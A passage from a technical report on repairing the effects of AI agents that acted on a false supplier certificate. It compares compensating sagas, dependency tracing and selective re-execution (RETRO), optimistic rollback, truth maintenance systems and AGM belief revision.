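| Cancellation fees | $2,500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

Both arrangements cancel the $20,000 order, which a restore could not do. The single saga undoes everything, including the slot and the invoice payment that should stand. Separate sagas leave the invoice payment in place and save $500 in fees, but $5,000 of goods that the company may not buy are still on the way. Separate sagas also release the slot, because the agent booked it as part of the purchase.

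Unnecessary compensations can also block necessary ones. In RAC's published pseudocode, the rollback stops at the first compensation that fails and sends the user an error. If one saga covered every action, RAC would cancel the second agent's order, withdraw the note and then ask the creditor for a refund. If the creditor refused, the rollback would stop, and the $20,000 order would stay in force until somebody read the error message.

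Someone would have to write a compensation for the email beforehand. Otherwise RAC would treat the email as harmless, and the customer would go on expecting the old date. Even with a compensation, RAC works in reverse order, so it would send the correction before the company had cancelled B's order or found another supplier, when there was no new date to give the customer.

To keep the slot, the system would need a record of the agent's second reason for booking it. SagaLLM's graph could include this as a condition that the slot is needed if B's order stands or if the other delivery is due. Chang and Geng didn't test such a case. According to Perera and colleagues, SagaLLM's generated code keeps its compensations in a stack and runs them from latest to earliest.

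## Tracing which actions used which data

The second agent's $5,000 order stayed in force because the sagas were separate and nothing connected the order to the purchase from B. A log that recorded every read and write as it happened could have shown the connection, since the second agent read a note that the purchasing agent had written. When a piece of data turns out to be bad, engineers can use such a log to find the steps that read it, then the steps that read their results, and repair only those steps.

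This approach doesn't require the agent to explain its reasons, which helps because a model's explanation may be wrong, as with the PocketOS deletion. A trace can also continue from one agent to another and reveal effects that nobody remembered or thought to look for.

### Finding the affected transactions

Databases can trace bad data in this way if they record enough information. *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks* (Jajodia, Ammann and Liu, 2001) studies attackers who use a legitimate user's access to change a price or a salary. The database commits the change like any other, and legitimate transactions that later read it spread the damage. A company that acted on a false premise has the same problem, even though nobody attacked it.

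Databases of the time didn't record what each transaction read, so they couldn't be used to identify which transactions had read corrupted values. A log for crash recovery mainly needs the writes. Jajodia and colleagues describe several ways to find the reads. The database can add them to the main log or keep a separate one, or engineers can analyse each type of transaction in advance to work out which items it reads.

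Transaction T2 depends on T1 if T2 read an item whose current value T1 had written. The affected transactions are all those that depend on the bad one, directly or through a chain of others. To find them, the repair program reads the log forwards and keeps a list of dirty items, meaning items whose current value came from a bad or affected transaction. In this invented example, T1 wrongly cuts a product's price:

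| Transaction | Reads | Writes | Result | Dirty items afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing | Price | Bad | Price |
| T2 | Price | Invoice | Affected | Price, invoice |
| T3 | Stock | Stock | Unaffected | Price, invoice |
| T4 | Invoice | Customer's balance | Affected | Price, invoice, balance |
| T5 | Manufacturer's price list | Price | Unaffected | Invoice, balance |
| T6 | Price | Quotation | Unaffected | Invoice, balance |

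T6 is unaffected because T5 had already replaced the wrong price without using it. The repair program restores the invoice and the balance to their last clean values and changes nothing else, so T5's new price stays. If the database stays open during the repair, new transactions can read the dirty items and spread the damage, so the program has to keep extending its list until it catches up.

Jajodia and colleagues also developed a method that saves more work by rewriting the history. It moves the unaffected transactions to the front, leaving the bad and affected ones at the back, and then looks for affected transactions it can also save. If a bad transaction added $100 to an account and a good one later added $30, the good one read a wrong balance but would have added $30 anyway. Tracing only what each transaction read would lead to undoing both. Saving the $30 requires also knowing what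 the transactions do.

### Re-running only what changed

Undoing T2 removes a wrong invoice, but the customer still owes money for the goods. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents RETRO, a recovery system for Linux that undoes the bad action and re-runs the legitimate work it influenced. Kim (2014) gives a fuller account in *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*.

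During normal operation, RETRO takes regular snapshots of the file system and logs programs' requests to the operating system, such as reading a file or starting another program. These form an *action history graph*, which links each action to the running program that performed it, the data it used and the data it changed.

In Kim's main example, an intruder called Eve adds an account for herself to the computer's password file. The administrator later adds an account for Alice, a legitimate user, and Alice logs in. Both of these later actions read the file that Eve changed, so a plain trace would mark both as affected. RETRO handles them as follows:

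1. The administrator identifies Eve's change as the bad action. RETRO restores the password file to an earlier version and replaces Eve's write with one that does nothing.
2. RETRO looks for later actions that read or changed the file, in their original order. The command that created Alice's account now has a different input, so RETRO runs it again. The file then contains Alice's account but not Eve's.
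3. Alice's login also read the whole file, but used only Alice's entry. RETRO re-runs just the function that looked up the entry. The function returns the same answer as before, so RETRO leaves the rest of the login alone.

The check in step 3 keeps a repair from spreading across the whole machine. In one test, an attacker had changed the administrator's password. RETRO repaired 1 running program and 4 files with the check, but 430 programs and 274 files without it.

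Re-running can also produce actions that should have happened but didn't. In the stock example from the previous section, running the reordering rule again on the correct count would place the missing order. Compensation can't do this, because there is no action to reverse.

RETRO has only limited ways to deal with effects outside the machine. If a program would have shown a user different text, RETRO emails the user the differences. If a program would have sent different data over the network, RETRO prompts the administrator to choose between ignoring the change, sending the new data and resolving it by hand.

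### What RETRO could repair and what it cost

Kim and colleagues tested RETRO on ten attacks. Two were by real intruders, who broke into a machine that the researchers had left open. The researchers designed two more to be especially difficult and took the other six from tests of Taser, an earlier recovery system. RETRO recovered from all ten. Kim and colleagues write in their summary that six recoveries needed no help from a person, but their results for the individual attacks list only five.

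The hardest case was a tampered version of the program that handles remote logins. Every later login had passed through it, so RETRO had to repair 530 programs, and the check on outputs didn't reduce that number. RETRO also couldn't repeat the users' side of each session, so the administrator had to redo the sessions by hand. Kim concedes that this wouldn't be practical on a real system.

Taser undid affected changes without re-running programs, and its accuracy depended on which dependencies it traced. When it tracked every dependency, it undid legitimate work in all six of its own test cases (over-retraction). Ignoring the types of dependency that caused most false alarms made it miss part of the attack in four of the same six cases (under-retraction).

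RETRO made programs 35% to 127% slower and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. The lower figures are for a website that handles submissions to an academic conference, tested with traffic from the half hour before a deadline. The higher ones come from deliberately extreme workloads, such as a web server sending small files as fast as it could. With a spare processor core to do the logging, the conference site lost almost no speed.

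RETRO deletes old log entries when it runs out of space, which limits how far back a repair can reach. Kim calculates that a 2 TB disk would hold two weeks of logs for the extreme workloads but over a year's worth for the conference site. A company that discovers a false certificate after a month would need a log that goes back at least that far. Repair can be quick even when the log is long. RETRO took 4.7 seconds to repair one small attack in a log of 5.7 million actions.

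RETRO relies on capturing all the dependencies and on actions giving essentially the same result when it reruns them on the same input. Kim therefore considers it a poor fit for services that interact heavily with users or other machines. A later system, AIRE, extends the method across several web services, but only if the other services also run AIRE or offer the functions it needs.

Even on a single machine, a harmless difference can force a system to re-run many actions. When RETRO re-ran the command that created Alice's account, Eve's account no longer existed, so the command would have given Alice a different user number, and RETRO would have had to re-run everything Alice had done since. Kim and colleagues avoided this by making RETRO try the original number first.

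### Programs that run on guesses

RETRO has to reconstruct what depended on a bad action that nobody expected. Some older systems are designed to act on guesses and undo the ones that turn out to be wrong. These systems are the closest match to an agent that acts on a premise it has identified as an assumption.

*Virtual Time* (Jefferson, 1985) describes a method for simulations that run on many processors at once. Each process simulates one object, such as a junction in a road network, and processes affect each other only by sending messages. Every message carries the simulated time at which it should take effect, and the receiver must handle its messages in order of these times. But a process can't detect whether a message with an earlier time is still on its way. It handles the messages it has without waiting, on the assumption that no earlier one will arrive.

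So that it can recover from a wrong guess, each process saves copies of its state and, for every message it sends, keeps an *antimessage*, which is an identical message with a negative sign. In Jefferson's example, a process has reached time 162 when a message arrives for time 135. The process restores its last saved state before 135, from time 119. It then sends the antimessages for everything it had sent between 135 and 162, and runs forward again with the late message in its proper place.

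When an antimessage meets its original in the receiver's queue, both disappear. If the receiver has already acted on the original, it rolls back too and sends antimessages of its own. The correction spreads as far as the error did, without any central record of which process depended on which. In the worst case, every process returns to the time of the first rollback, but none goes back further. The method also works at very large scale. Jefferson's later history of it mentions a run with 250 million simulated objects on almost 2 million processor cores.

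Antimessages work only if every receiver follows the same rules. In the supplier case, if the purchasing agent sent the second agent an antimessage for the note, the second agent could return to its state before reading the note and deal with its own order. But the customer can't unread an email. Jefferson's system avoids this problem by holding back all output to the outside world until no message can arrive that would cancel it. It can calculate when that point has come because it knows the simulated time of every process and every undelivered message. An agent can't calculate such a point for a certificate, which may turn out to be false at any time.

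Jefferson's system always guesses that no earlier message will arrive, while HOPE lets programmers choose what to guess. *Formal Semantics for Expressing Optimism* (Cowan and Lutfiyya, 1995) sets out a model in which a program marks an assumption as a guess and carries on as if it were true. If the program later affirms the guess, the work based on it stands. If the program denies the guess, HOPE returns to the point where the program made it, rolls back any other process that had come to depend on it, and continues on an alternative path that the programmer wrote. HOPE was meant to make programs faster. A program that needs an answer from a distant computer can guess the answer and keep working until the real one arrives, and *Performance benefits of optimistic programming* (Cowan, Lutfiyya and Bauer, 1995) reports that this made a test application faster.

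An agent could use HOPE's scheme for assumptions it recognises. It could mark "B's certificate is valid" as a guess, buy from B, and deny the guess if the certifying body objected. But the purchasing agent read that B was certified and had no particular reason to treat this as a guess. If it marked every statement it read as a guess, it would have to keep its saved states for as long as any of those statements might prove false. HOPE also treats everything a process does after a guess as dependent on that guess. If one process handled all the purchasing agent's work, denying the guess would also roll back the invoice payment.

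### Tracing through a context window

Language-model agents have the same difficulty more generally. Whatever an agent reads stays in its context window until the agent's software removes or shortens it, and the model receives the whole context each time it chooses a step. A trace based only on reads and writes therefore treats the certificate as an input to every later step, including the payment of an unrelated invoice. If an agent reads a false statement at step 10 of a 200-step job, the trace marks the remaining 190 steps as affected. If another agent reads something written in one of those steps, the trace also marks everything that agent does afterward.

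Leaving the context out of the trace causes the opposite error. The order would look unaffected because nothing would link it to the certificate. Taser involved the same trade-off between tracking too much and too little.

RETRO took an approach between the two by tracing individual functions inside programs. It could treat the lookup of Alice's entry as a separate function with its own input and output. A model's choice of a step isn't divided into such functions, so the trace has to treat the whole context as one input. Some agent systems narrow the trace by giving each part of a job its own smaller context.

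RETRO's check on outputs is also less reliable with a model. Agents usually run models with some randomness, so the same context can lead to a differently worded email or a different choice between two equally good warehouse slots. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of coming out differently because of this randomness. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one difference is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Each difference then enters the context for later steps, just as Alice's new user number would have affected everything Alice did later.

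Engineers can reduce false alarms by comparing only the details that matter. Two orders are equivalent if they have the same supplier, quantity and price, whatever the model wrote before placing them. Emails are harder to compare because a person or program has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing.

They can also repeat a step many times with the original premise and many times with the corrected one. If the agent books the slot in 19 of 20 runs with a valid certificate and in 18 of 20 with an invalid one, the certificate probably made little difference. But that takes 40 runs for a single step, and it shows how the model tends to behave, not what caused the original booking. The runs must also use simulated tools, or the agent will make real bookings.

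### Tracing in the supplier case

The table compares two traces that start from the false certificate. One follows the agents' whole contexts. The other relies on the strong assumption that the agents correctly listed the records they used for each step.

| Step | Trace through whole contexts | Trace through listed records | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval of B | Affected | Affected | Undo |
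| 2. Order for $20,000 | Affected | Affected | Cancel |
| 3. Warehouse slot | Affected | Affected | Keep |
| 4. Email | Affected | Affected | Correct |
| 5. Unrelated invoice | Affected | Unaffected | Keep |
| 6. Note about B | Affected | Affected | Withdraw |
| 7. Order for $5,000 | Affected | Affected | Cancel |

Both traces lead to the second agent's order, because that agent read the note. The company can use either trace to decide which compensations to run, and would then cancel both orders for $2,500. With the listed records, it would also leave the invoice payment alone. Neither arrangement of sagas could both cancel the second order and leave the payment alone.

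Both traces also mark the warehouse slot, because the agent used B's order when it booked the slot. The agent also used the unrelated delivery, but a trace marks a step as affected if any of its inputs was bad. Neither trace shows whether the agent would have booked the slot without B's order.

The company could answer that question with RETRO's method, by running the booking again without B's order. An ordinary booking program would find the other delivery and request the same slot, so the original booking would stand. A language model might do the same, or it might pick a slot an hour later that suits the delivery equally well. The company would then give up a slot it had good reason to keep, unless the agent had recorded the other delivery as a reason when it made the booking.

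## Recording the reasons for beliefs and actions

Tracing marked the warehouse slot as affected because a trace records what the agent used, but not which of those things it needed. A *truth maintenance system* is a program that also records what was needed, by storing each belief with its justifications. When a premise fails, the program uses this record to find which beliefs no longer have a valid justification, without rerunning any step or estimating what a model would have done.

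With the reasons recorded, a system can determine mechanically which beliefs to retract. Beliefs that depended on the certificate are withdrawn and the rest stay, whether an agent formed them a minute or two months after reading it. It also doesn't matter which agent formed a belief or whether anyone remembers forming it.

### From circuit analysis to truth maintenance

The idea of recording reasons comes from a program for analysing electronic circuits. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes EL, a set of rules that deduces facts about a circuit from other facts. With each deduced fact, the system stores the earlier facts and the rule that produced it. Users can read these justifications to follow the analysis, and the system uses them to narrow its search when a line of analysis fails.

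A puzzle in de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) shows how much computation this saves. A program has to set x, y and z to 0 or 1. It computes a number a from x, b from y and c from z, and each computation is slow. The rules are that a must differ from b, and b from c. Working out all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 of these computations.

An ordinary search backtracks to its latest choice whenever it fails. After trying x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0, it tries z = 1, even though a and b conflict regardless of z. The search takes 14 computations, eight of which repeat results it had found and discarded while backtracking.

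*Dependency-directed backtracking* uses the stored justifications to avoid both kinds of waste. The program goes straight back to y, the latest choice that contributed to the clash, and records that x = 0 and y = 0 can't both hold. It also keeps every result that doesn't depend on the choice it changes. Ordinary backtracking, like a rollback, discards valid work just because it came later.

### Doyle's system

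In 1979 Jon Doyle published a general-purpose truth maintenance system that other programs could use to store their reasons. In de Kleer's account, a problem solver draws conclusions, and the truth maintenance system records them and determines which ones currently hold. The truth maintenance system doesn't interpret the statements it records, so it can detect that a conclusion has lost its reason but can't evaluate whether the reason was good. For an AI agent, the language model would be the problem solver.

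Each statement has a *node*, which the system labels IN if the statement has a valid justification and OUT if it has none. Changing the label from IN to OUT therefore retracts the statement.

A justification is valid when every node on its *in-list* is IN and every node on its *out-list* is OUT. A node needs only one valid justification to be IN. A justification with both lists empty is always valid, and the system uses one to represent something it takes as given.

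The out-list allows an agent to rely on a statement until it learns otherwise. For the statement "B's certificate is valid", the in-list could contain "B's file includes a certificate" and the out-list "The certifying body has reported a fault". The agent can rely on the certificate without first proving that no fault exists. If the body reports a fault, the justification stops being valid.

A node may have several valid justifications, but the system marks one of them as its current support. When a justification fails, relabelling works as follows:

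1. The program clears the label of the node that has lost its current support. It then clears every node whose current support relied on a cleared node, and continues until it finds no more.
2. It goes back over the cleared nodes, using only labels that are already settled. It labels a node IN if one of its justifications is valid, and OUT if all of them have failed. Each new label may settle others, so it repeats this step until nothing changes.
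3. Any nodes still without a label depend on one another in a circle. If the circle involves only in-lists, the program labels them all OUT.

### Relabelling the supplier case

Suppose both agents store their reasons in one shared record, and the certifying body then reports that B's certificate is invalid. The node for that report becomes IN, which invalidates the only justification for relying on the certificate. The table shows what the program does next. At this stage, the nodes for the seven steps represent decisions such as "order 400 units from B".

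| Node | What it needs | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's certificate is valid | A certificate on file and no reported fault | Cleared | OUT, because of the report |
| 1. Approve B | A valid certificate | Cleared | OUT |
| 2. Order 400 units from B | The approval | Cleared | OUT |
| 3. Book the warehouse slot | Either the order from B or the unrelated delivery | Cleared | IN, because the other delivery is still due |
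| 4. Promise the customer a date | The order from B | Cleared | OUT |
| 5. Pay the invoice | The invoice | Untouched | Still IN |
| 6. Note that B is the cheapest certified supplier | A valid certificate and the price comparison | Cleared | OUT, although the prices still stand |
| 7. Order $5,000 of goods from B | The note | Cleared | OUT |

The program clears the slot because the slot's current support was the order from B. In the second pass, it finds the other justification, the unrelated delivery, and makes that the current support. If the delivery had already been the current support, the program wouldn't have cleared the slot.

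Truth maintenance gives the right answer for all seven steps here because the record contained every reason from the start. None of the earlier methods got all seven right.

The labels can also change back. If the certifying body withdrew its report because it had confused B with another firm, the approval and everything based on it would return to IN without any new reasoning. But the program can only restore conclusions that the agent had already drawn. If the agent had compared suppliers while B was OUT, it would have to repeat the comparison with B included. De Kleer found that most ways of filling such gaps either missed conclusions or repeated work.

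### Reasons that go round in a circle

Agents that read each other's notes can easily use a belief as evidence for itself. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a note that B is certified, citing the certificate. The second agent copies this into a shared supplier list, citing the note. A week later the purchasing agent sees the list and adds it as a second reason for the note.

Once the certificate fails, the note and the list still support each other. Labelling both IN satisfies every justification, so a program that checked each node separately would never remove the error. Doyle's system requires *well-founded* support, which means that a chain of reasons has to end in something outside the circle. The system enforces this by clearing labels before looking for new support, so that neither the note nor the list can become IN until the other does.

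Circles that pass through an out-list cause a different problem. For example, an agent might have a rule to order stock unless enough is already on order. Once the agent decides to order, enough is on order, so the decision loses its reason. But if the agent drops the decision, the reason returns. No labelling satisfies the rule, and de Kleer warns that such loops can keep the program running forever and take a lot of computation to detect. Adding dates to the statements solves this case, because "Too little was on order on 3 March" remains true after the agent places the order.

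### De Kleer's assumption-based system

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so if two assumptions conflict, it has to give one up. Suppose the certifying body's online register has no entry for B. Either the certificate is invalid or the register is out of date. Doyle's system rejects one assumption and adds a justification for rejecting it that cites the other. If it rejects the certificate and the register later proves to be out of date, that justification fails and the belief in the certificate returns. But the system has no good way of deciding which assumption to reject. The theory of belief revision, which works without recorded justifications, provides rules for such choices.

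De Kleer built programs that found faults in circuits by assuming that each component worked and seeing which assumptions led to contradictions. These programs had to compare several inconsistent sets of assumptions, so de Kleer designed a system that could hold them all at once.

In this system, an *environment* is a set of assumptions. The *label* of a node is no longer IN or OUT but a list of environments, each of which is enough to derive the node. A *nogood* is a set of assumptions that conflict. The label has to be:

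- consistent, so that no environment contains a nogood;
- sound, so that the node follows from every environment listed;
- complete, so that every consistent set of assumptions from which the node follows contains a listed environment;
- minimal, so that no listed environment contains another.

The approval of B and the $20,000 order both have the label {certificate valid}. The note's label is {certificate valid, prices correct}, a single environment with two assumptions. The slot's label has two environments, {certificate valid} and {other delivery due}.

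To find out what is still justified without the certificate, the program takes the assumptions the company still accepts and checks whether they include every assumption in at least one of a node's environments. They include {other delivery due}, so the slot is still justified. They don't include everything the note needs, so the note isn't. The check doesn't require any relabelling, so the company can also run it before anything goes wrong, for example to see how many orders would lose their justification if an unverified certificate turned out to be false.

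The program builds labels by combining them. Suppose a conclusion needs two other nodes. One holds in {A, B} and {B, C, D}, and the other holds in {A, C} and {D, E}. De Kleer's example includes the nogood {A, B, E}. Joining each environment of one node to each environment of the other gives four candidates:

| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| {A, B, C} | Keep |
| {A, B, D, E} | Drop, because it contains the nogood |
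| {A, B, C, D} | Drop, because {A, B, C} is already enough |
| {B, C, D, E} | Keep |

Labels also help show whether justifications are independent. Suppose the company approved B because of its certificate and because a trade directory lists B as certified. If the directory's only source was the same certificate, and this is recorded, both justifications lead to the same environment. The approval's label then contains only that environment, and the approval loses its support if the certificate turns out to be invalid.

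When the register has no entry for B, the system records {certificate valid, register up to date} as a nogood and discards only conclusions that need both assumptions, so those that depend on just one remain available. This suits a diagnosis in which several explanations are worth pursuing, but a company must eventually choose whether to cancel the order or let it go ahead. De Kleer acknowledges that older systems aim to find one solution, and that making the new system look for fewer than all solutions takes extra work.

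### The number of environments

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments. Five assumptions give 32, and 1,000 give a number with 302 digits. De Kleer still considered the system practical with 1,000 assumptions, because it rarely has to construct more than a tiny fraction of the environments. A conclusion that follows from one environment also follows from every consistent environment that contains it, so the program stores only the smallest. A nogood rules out every environment that contains it. With five assumptions, the nogood {A, B, E} rules out four of the 32 environments. Conflicts usually show up in small sets of assumptions, which rule out the most environments.

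The number of environments in a label can still grow exponentially if independent support is common. If a decision needs ten beliefs, and either of two separate assumptions could support each belief, the decision's label has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. An agent that needs only the current answer can avoid this growth by using Doyle's labels.

Designers must also decide in advance what the company may want to retract. De Kleer adds an extra assumption, such as "the agent read the certificate correctly", to a justification and declares that assumption false if the justification has to be withdrawn. Deleting the justification itself can force the program to revise its nogoods and potentially recalculate the label of every node.

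### Delete-and-rederive in databases

The same problem arises in databases with *materialised views*, which are stored results computed from other tables. When a row is deleted from one of those tables, the database must determine which results no longer follow. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) presents a method that counts the ways each result can be derived and deletes a result when its count reaches zero. The slot's count would fall from two to one, so the slot would stay.

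Counting fails when reasons form a circle. If the note and the supplier list each supported the other, both would keep a count of one after the certificate had gone. Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017) explain in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* that the method works only for rules whose results never feed back into themselves.

For rules whose results feed back into the same rules, Gupta and colleagues proposed *delete-and-rederive*. The database first deletes everything that depends on the removed row, including results that have other support. It then restores whatever it can derive from the remaining data, and anything that follows from the restored results. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) gives the example of a view that lists which points in a network can reach which others. The database may delete the entry for points 3 and 4 because one route between them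 is gone, then restore it because a direct link remains.

These two stages closely match the two passes of Doyle's relabelling, but the database doesn't store a justification for each result. It has to look for another derivation by working backwards through its rules, which can be slow. Hu and colleagues describe a case that can be pictured as 1,000 orders, each containing one item that is in every order and one that is in no other. A view lists every pair of items that appear in the same order. Building the view takes about 4,000 matches. If someone then removes the 1,000 unique items, checking whether any of the deleted pairs still hold takes about a million matches.

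An alternative method, Backward/Forward, looks for other support before deleting a result, and is often but not always faster. Hu and colleagues combined each method with counting, which usually made it faster, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

The program has to finish relabelling before anyone sends a cancellation. A database can delete a result and restore it a moment later without anyone noticing, but a company that gave up the real warehouse slot during the first stage could lose it to another firm before the second stage put it back. Cancellations have to wait in Doyle's system too because, as de Kleer notes, a belief may switch between IN and OUT many times while the system resolves a contradiction.

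### Decisions and events

A truth maintenance system can withdraw the reason for an order, but B has still accepted the order. If the record contained a single node, "We have ordered 400 units from B", and that node went OUT with the certificate, the purchasing agent would no longer believe it had an order with B and would buy the units a second time, as it did after the rollback.

Each action therefore needs two nodes, one for the decision and one for the event. The decision, "Buy 400 units from B", is justified by the approval. The event, "B accepted our order for 400 units on 4 March", is justified by B's confirmation. When the certificate fails, the decision goes OUT but the event stays IN, because the order exists whether or not the company had a good reason to place it. If the company later learned that the confirmation was forged, the event would go OUT, but only to correct the record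 of what happened.

The two labels together show what the company has to do:

| Decision | Event | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| IN | IN | Keep the result, and don't repeat the action |
| IN | OUT | Carry out the action |
| OUT | IN | Repair the effect |
| OUT | OUT | Do nothing |

Doyle's two lists can express the third row directly. The node "This order needs repair" has the event on its in-list, and the decision and "The repair is complete" on its out-list. The node becomes IN as soon as the decision loses its support, and goes OUT when B confirms the cancellation. If the certificate turns out to be valid before anyone has cancelled, the decision returns to IN and the repair node goes OUT.

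This report proposes this construction. Neither Doyle's system, as de Kleer describes it, nor de Kleer's own includes it. Recent agent systems have parts of it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep outdated decisions as history, and Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, preserve findings that have independent support. Neither system derives a duty to repair effects in the outside world.

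In the supplier case, five decisions go OUT while their events stay IN, and only those five steps need repair. For the slot and the invoice, the decision and the event both stay IN, so the agent neither reverses nor repeats those steps.

The obligations don't specify how to make the repairs, so the company still needs the compensations prepared for each tool. But the record can help with their timing. If a message giving the customer a new date has the replacement order on its in-list, the agent can't send the message until that order exists.

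Repairs are actions too, so they need the same two nodes. Suppose the company cancels the order and then learns that the certifying body had reported the wrong firm. The decision to cancel goes OUT, but the order is still cancelled. The company is now obliged to remedy the cancellation, perhaps by asking B to reinstate the order.

### Can an agent supply its reasons?

All of this depends on the agent recording its reasons explicitly and completely, which it may not do. If it doesn't record that an unrelated delivery also needs the slot, the company gives up the slot unnecessarily. If it records the price as its reason for ordering from B but omits the approval, the order stays IN after the certificate fails. The second mistake is harder to catch because the order doesn't appear on the list of repairs for someone to check, as an unnecessary cancellation would.

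EL could record the reasons for its conclusions because it reached each one by applying a written rule, so it could store the rule and the facts it used. A language model doesn't choose its next step this way. If the reasons it gives are wrong, a truth maintenance system can't detect the error because it doesn't examine what the statements mean. De Kleer noted that deciding which assumptions to record could be difficult even in conventional programs.

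The company needs reliable reasons for the steps that have effects, not a record of everything that influenced the model. Its software can enforce many of these reasons. A purchasing tool can refuse orders from unapproved suppliers and automatically add the supplier's approval to the justification for each order it accepts. The approval tool can require and record a certificate in the same way. These links are reliable regardless of the model's reasoning, because the tools wouldn't have allowed the order without the approval and the certificate.

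Enforcement would also catch the second agent's $5,000 order. That order has to pass the same approval check, so when the approval goes OUT, the order does too, even if nobody recorded that the agent had read the note.

The slot is harder because no rule requires an agent to give a second reason for a booking. The booking form could ask for every delivery that will use the slot, but the agent might still list only one. Before releasing the slot, the company could check its delivery schedule for other uses. For the note, the program can partly check the justification against a log of what the agent read. If the agent cites a price comparison it never opened, the program can reject the justification. If the agent opened the certificate but didn't cite it, the program can flag a possible missing premise for review.

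## Revising beliefs without recorded reasons

A truth maintenance system works only if the agent correctly records the reasons for its beliefs. The formal theory of belief revision doesn't need those records. Under this theory, an agent that learns something new gives up just enough of its current beliefs to stay consistent and keeps the rest, whether or not it remembers why it came to believe them.

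The main argument for this approach is that information takes effort to acquire, so an agent shouldn't discard any unnecessarily. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, calls this "the criterion of informational economy". The approach also suits cases where the sources of beliefs are missing. For example, a company may find a month later that its purchasing agent's memory is full of statements about suppliers, prices and deliveries, with no record of where they came from.

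### The AGM theory

The standard version is AGM, named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set*, K, which contains every logical consequence of its members. This is an idealisation, since such a set is infinite. K is best understood as everything the agent is committed to believing, not everything it has thought of.

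Three operations change a belief set:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds the statement p and everything that follows from p together with K.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, withdraws p and adds nothing. This is retraction in its pure form.
- *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

The *Levi identity* defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p". To accept that the certificate is invalid, the agent first stops believing that it is valid and then adds the new fact.

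Contraction has to satisfy six basic postulates:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p is a belief set | The result contains all its own consequences |
| Success | p ∉ K ÷ p, unless p is a logical truth | The agent really does stop believing p |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | The agent gains no new beliefs |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | If the agent didn't believe p, nothing changes |
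| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q | Wording makes no difference |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Restoring p restores every old belief |

The corresponding postulates for revision require the result to contain the new statement (p ∈ K ∗ p) and to be consistent unless p contradicts itself. If p doesn't conflict with anything in K, revision is the same as expansion.

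### Three sentences by hand

Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to give up. Suppose the purchasing agent believes three things about B:

- f: B's file contains a certificate.
- f → c: if B's file contains a certificate, B holds a valid one.
- c: B holds a valid certificate.

The certifying body then reports ¬c. The agent must withdraw c and at least one of f and the rule f → c, because together they imply c.

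*Partial meet contraction*, the AGM method, starts by finding the *remainders*, which are the largest parts of K that don't imply c. It then selects the best remainders and keeps the beliefs they have in common. If f and c are the only basic statements in the language, there are two remainders. One consists of f and its consequences. The other consists of "the file contains a certificate exactly when B holds a valid one" and its consequences, which include the rule. Adding any other belief from K to either remainder would make it imply c again.

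| Selected remainder | What the agent still believes | After adding ¬c |
|---|---|---|
| The first | The file contains a certificate | The certificate in the file is no good |
| The second | The file contains a certificate exactly when B holds a valid one | The file contains no certificate |
| Both | If B holds a valid certificate, its file contains one | B holds no valid certificate, and the file may contain anything |

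Selecting every remainder, as in the last row, is too cautious. Gärdenfors cites a proof that if an agent always does this, adding a fact that contradicts its beliefs leaves it with only that fact and its consequences. Always selecting just one remainder leaves the agent with too many beliefs. After adding a contradicting fact, it has a firm opinion on every question its language can express, however little it knew before.

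To make the selection, the agent needs a ranking called *epistemic entrenchment*, and it gives up the lowest-ranked beliefs first. Anyone can check f by opening the file, so f should rank above the rule. The postulates for entrenchment then give c the same rank as the rule. It can't rank higher because c implies the rule, f → c, and it can't rank lower because f and the rule together imply c.

When the agent withdraws c, it keeps a belief q only if "c or q" ranks above c. "c or f" ranks at least as high as f, so the agent keeps f. "c or (f → c)" is equivalent to the rule, which ranks level with c, so the agent drops the rule. This leaves the agent with the beliefs in the first row of the table, which is the sensible result.

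The postulates don't prevent a poor ranking from producing a poor result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) notes that the postulates permit an agent to discard everything else it believes whenever a new fact contradicts its beliefs. Later work adds conditions that limit changes to beliefs on the same subject as the new fact.

### Gärdenfors and Doyle on reasons

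Truth maintenance follows what philosophers call the *foundations theory*, which requires every belief to have a justification. Under the *coherence theory*, a belief can stay as long as it fits with the others. Gärdenfors argued for the coherence theory in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990). Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, defended recorded reasons against each of Gärdenfors's arguments.

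One argument came from psychology experiments, in which people rarely remember why they believe something and often go on believing it after the original evidence has been discredited. Doyle replied that a useful machine needn't work this way, and that people may prefer a system that reasons better than they do.

Gärdenfors also considered it "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs", and thought the effort seldom worthwhile because justifications rarely fail. Doyle compared the running times of the two approaches. If justifications have only in-lists, the time to relabel every belief grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs, though out-lists can make it exponential. A method based on entrenchment can take exponential time even if the entrenchment ranking never changes, and the ranking has to change whenever the agent learns that one belief bears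 on another.

The remaining argument was that a ranking already contains the reasons. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If Oscar wears it only because of the rain, a suitable ranking makes the agent give up the belief about the hat when it gives up the belief about the rain. Gärdenfors considered a general definition in which p is a reason for q if giving up p means giving up q. Doyle pointed out that this fails for a belief with two independent reasons. The warehouse slot, for example, survives the loss of either delivery, so neither delivery counts as a reason for it under this definition.

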